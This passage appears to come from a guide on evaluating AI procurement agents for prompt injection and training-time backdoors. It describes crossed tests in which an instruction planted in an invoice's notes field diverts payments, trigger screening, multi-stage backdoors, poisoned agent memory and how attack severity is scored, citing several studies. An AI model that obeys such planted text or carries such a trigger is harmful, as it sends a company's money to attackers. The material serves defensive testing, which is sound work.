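Both models obey the injected instruction about equally often, so replacing the vendor's model with the reference would barely reduce this weakness. The company would do better to restrict payments or harden whichever model it chooses. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 1-point difference is roughly −3 to 5 points, so the vendor's training may have slightly increased or reduced the weakness.

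The response to the trigger is in the candidate's weights. The reference read the same phrase in the same invoices and never paid the wrong account, so the phrase isn't simply confusing. The company should reject the candidate, because better invoice screening would deal with only this one phrase.

Without the trigger column, the reference has 8 wrong payments in 400 runs (2%) and the candidate has 10 (2.5%). These results would give the company no reason to reject the candidate. Running ten times as many tests in the same two environments would measure the shared weakness more precisely but still not reveal the backdoor.

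Removing the reference row would cause a different mistake. The company would see that a phrase on an invoice diverts 82% of payments, but it wouldn't know whether the vendor had trained the model to do this or whether the phrase would work on any model. It might switch vendors even though the same phrase would work on the new vendor's model.

Boisvert and colleagues made this kind of comparison in *Malice in Agentland* by testing student models before and after training on poisoned traces, but they used only one injection on each benchmark. Testing a differently worded injection as well would help show whether the students had learned to obey that particular text or injections in general.

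### What the crossed test assumes

The subtraction isolates a fault in the candidate's weights only if everything else is the same for both models. Vendors often supply a prompt template with a model, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* warns that a compromised template can carry hidden instructions. If the candidate ran with the vendor's template and the reference with the company's own, a malicious template would look like a backdoor in the weights. The company should first run both models with its own template, then test the vendor's template on the reference.

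The company also needs a reference model it can trust. If the starting model already contained the backdoor, both models might divert 164 of 200 payments and D would be zero, so the company should read the six counts as well as the difference. A second reference, fine-tuned by the company on verified invoices, would help show whether procurement training alone changes how a model handles injections.

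Safeguards outside the model can hide its unsafe behavior from a test. If the payment system rejected any account that isn't in the supplier records, it would block all 164 triggered payments, and a test that counted only completed payments would give the candidate a perfect score. The company should count attempted payments too, because a backdoored model might also do something that the payment system doesn't check.

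If the vendor responds by training the model further, the company has to repeat every test in the table. Boisvert and colleagues gave a backdoored τ-Bench agent three rounds of reinforcement learning on clean tasks. Its task completion rate rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the backdoor's attack success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%.

### Finding a trigger to insert

A framework built for environment attacks can also test for faults that came from training, because many triggers are things the agent reads. In the web experiments in *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert and colleagues used DoomArena to insert the trigger as a page element visible to the agent but not to a person. They already knew the trigger, but a company buying an agent would have to learn or guess it.

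Guessing the trigger works better with many candidates and few runs of each. If a backdoor fires 82% of the time, three runs with the right trigger have a 1 − 0.18³ = 99.4% chance of showing it. At three runs each, the 200 runs in the trigger column could screen 66 candidates, such as dates, document types and common payment terms. A wrong payment would justify a full test of that candidate on both models, with new invoices. The chance drops to about 49% for a backdoor that fires only 20% of the time, so screening is mainly useful for backdoors that fire often.

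Some backdoors need more than one trigger. In *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025), the first trigger is a rare phrase in the user's request, and the later ones are text the agent encounters as it works towards the attacker's goal. A tester who put only one of these into an invoice could easily see no sign of the backdoor. With 20 candidate phrases for the request and 20 for the invoice, there are 400 pairs to try, or 1,200 runs if each pair is tested three times.

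*Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) excludes direct changes to a model's weights from its study of behavioural monitoring, on the grounds that detecting them requires inspecting the model. But a tester who has the trigger can detect such a backdoor from the agent's behaviour. If the tester doesn't know the trigger, inspection may be the only practical way to find candidate triggers. For example, comparing the two models' activations might suggest a topic that the vendor's training data shouldn't have covered.

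### Cost and access

The crossed test above takes 2 × 3 × 200 = 1,200 runs. Putting the injected instruction in a tool description as well would add 400. Training-based tests usually take more resources because every variation needs its own fine-tuned model. To compare clean data with three levels of poison in two sizes of model, a researcher must train eight models. After training, Boisvert and colleagues ran three trials of each τ-Bench experiment in *Malice in Agentland*, with 115 tasks per trial in the retail tests, but only two trials of each WebArena experiment because of the computation required.

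A customer of a hosted model usually can't run training-based tests on it, but the crossed test doesn't change any weights. If the host offers both the vendor's version and the model it came from, the customer can run all six cells by sending ordinary requests. The host might update a model without changing its name, so the customer should run both models in the same period and record the exact versions.

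A developer who holds the weights can do all of this and also run the training-based tests, which are most worthwhile when the result could change a decision. For example, a company choosing between two suppliers of training data, or deciding how to screen that data, has good reason to poison a copy and see what gets through. That experiment is of little use to a company that never trains its own models, which could spend the money on testing attacks through invoices and tool descriptions.

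### How much damage an attack does

An attack success rate counts a diverted payment of $50 the same as one of $50,000, and most benchmarks don't report severity separately. In their review of prompt injection research, Wang and colleagues found that four of the five benchmarks they compared relied mainly on yes-or-no checks.

Zou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Success to Attack Severity*, measured the harm from false records in an agent's memory. They gave the agent the same task with a clean memory and with an altered one, and scored each run by the share of the task's requirements it failed to meet. If L is this loss, the severity of an altered record is

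severity = average of [L(altered memory) − L(clean memory)].

Counterfactual memory regret measures how much worse an agent does with a false memory record than with a clean memory. Suppose a payment has four requirements: the right supplier, amount, account and date. If the agent meets all four with a clean memory, a false record that changes only the date has a severity of 0.25, and one that changes the supplier, amount and account has a severity of 0.75. A pass-or-fail score would be the same for both.

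The difference also affects which attacks a tester finds. Zou and colleagues compared ways of choosing false records from one fixed set. Choosing the records that succeeded most often raised the attack success rate by 17.8 percentage points over random choice, but raised severity by only 0.013. Choosing for severity raised severity by 0.100, and the attack success rate stayed high. A tester who searches only for a high success rate can therefore miss the most damaging attacks.

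An attack can have a positive success rate and a negative severity, because the success rate includes only the tasks that the attack spoiled, not any that it improved. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo tasks, an earlier attack called DrunkAgent had a success rate of 10.6% and a severity of −0.136 (95% interval about −0.24 to −0.03), meaning that the agent did better on average with the altered memory.

This measure of severity has its own limits. It gives every requirement equal weight, so a late payment counts as much as a payment to a thief. In the AgentDojo tests, it also depends on whether the agent did the user's task, so an agent that paid the right bill but secretly sent the company's bank details to an attacker might show no loss. Finding the most severe record took up to 800 pairs of runs per case, on copies of the agent that the attacker could reset, and a real supplier might not have such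 copies.

The purchasing company can measure damage in money instead. In a made-up example, one attack succeeds in 10 of 200 runs and diverts an average of $400 per success, which is $20 per attack delivered. Another succeeds in 2 of 200 runs but diverts an average of $60,000 per success, which is $600 per attack delivered. The second attack does thirty times the damage despite succeeding a fifth as often. To find such cases, the test invoices need to cover the range of amounts the agent handles in practice. With only two successes, the $600 estimate is very uncertain, so the report should include the individual amounts.

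### What a report should state

Baek and colleagues found that studies of agent security often fail to record the full state of the agent's run, which makes results hard to reproduce. Some recent benchmarks keep better records. *MetaPI* (2026) files each result under a code calculated from the attack, the defence, the system prompt, the limit on steps and the identity of every model that could affect the outcome. If any of these changes, the code changes too, so a tester can't accidentally reuse an old result for a new agent.

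A report should state how it counts attacks that fail to be delivered, because researchers treat these failures differently. *MetaPI* keeps some attacks in its results, counted as unsuccessful, even though the payload failed a delivery check or a technical fault stopped the run. A report should therefore also give the number of attacks attempted and the number delivered.

The scoring rule should specify who or what decides that an attack succeeded. *INFUSE* (2026) labels scores from fixed programs separately from those given by a language model, and its judge doesn't count an agent as compromised for merely quoting or discussing the attacker's text. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) uses a language model only to judge free text, such as the body of an email. The judge is given only that text from the run, and two of its three answers must agree. The threshold for success also matters.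 In the public competition, Dziemian and colleagues required the agent's reply to score above 7 out of 10 on every criterion, and they say they did not tune this threshold on their data.

"Utility under attack" also has more than one meaning. *RAISED* (2026) defines it as the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task, while AgentDojo also requires that the attack had no side effects. If an agent pays the right bill in 80 of 100 attacked runs but also pays the attacker in 20 of those 80, its utility under attack is 80% by the first definition and 60% by the second.

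Utility without an attack can't replace this measure. In one web test, DoomArena added a judge that stopped the agent whenever it detected an attack. GPT-4o's attack success rate fell from 80.7% to zero, and the share of tasks it completed without an attack fell only from 21.2% to 18.6%. But under attack it completed no tasks, compared with 11.4% without the judge. Anyone able to place a hostile banner on a page could have stopped the agent from working.

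The following table lists the minimum that a report should state, filled in for the invented test of the vendor's model.

| Item | Entry for the crossed test |
|---|---|
| Attacker access | A supplier can write invoices; the vendor controls the candidate's weights and may pose as a supplier |
| Surface | The notes field of the invoice, for both the injected instruction and the suspected trigger |
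| Weights tested | The vendor's starting model and the delivered candidate, with exact versions and the numerical precision used in production |
| Attempt budget | One fixed injection and one suspected trigger, 200 runs per cell, with no revision after failures |
| Delivery | The number of runs in which the planted text appeared in the model's input |
| Scoring rule | A program counts any attempted payment to an account that doesn't belong to the supplier, and records the amount |
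| Utility | The share of invoices paid correctly, with no other payment, in each of the six cells |
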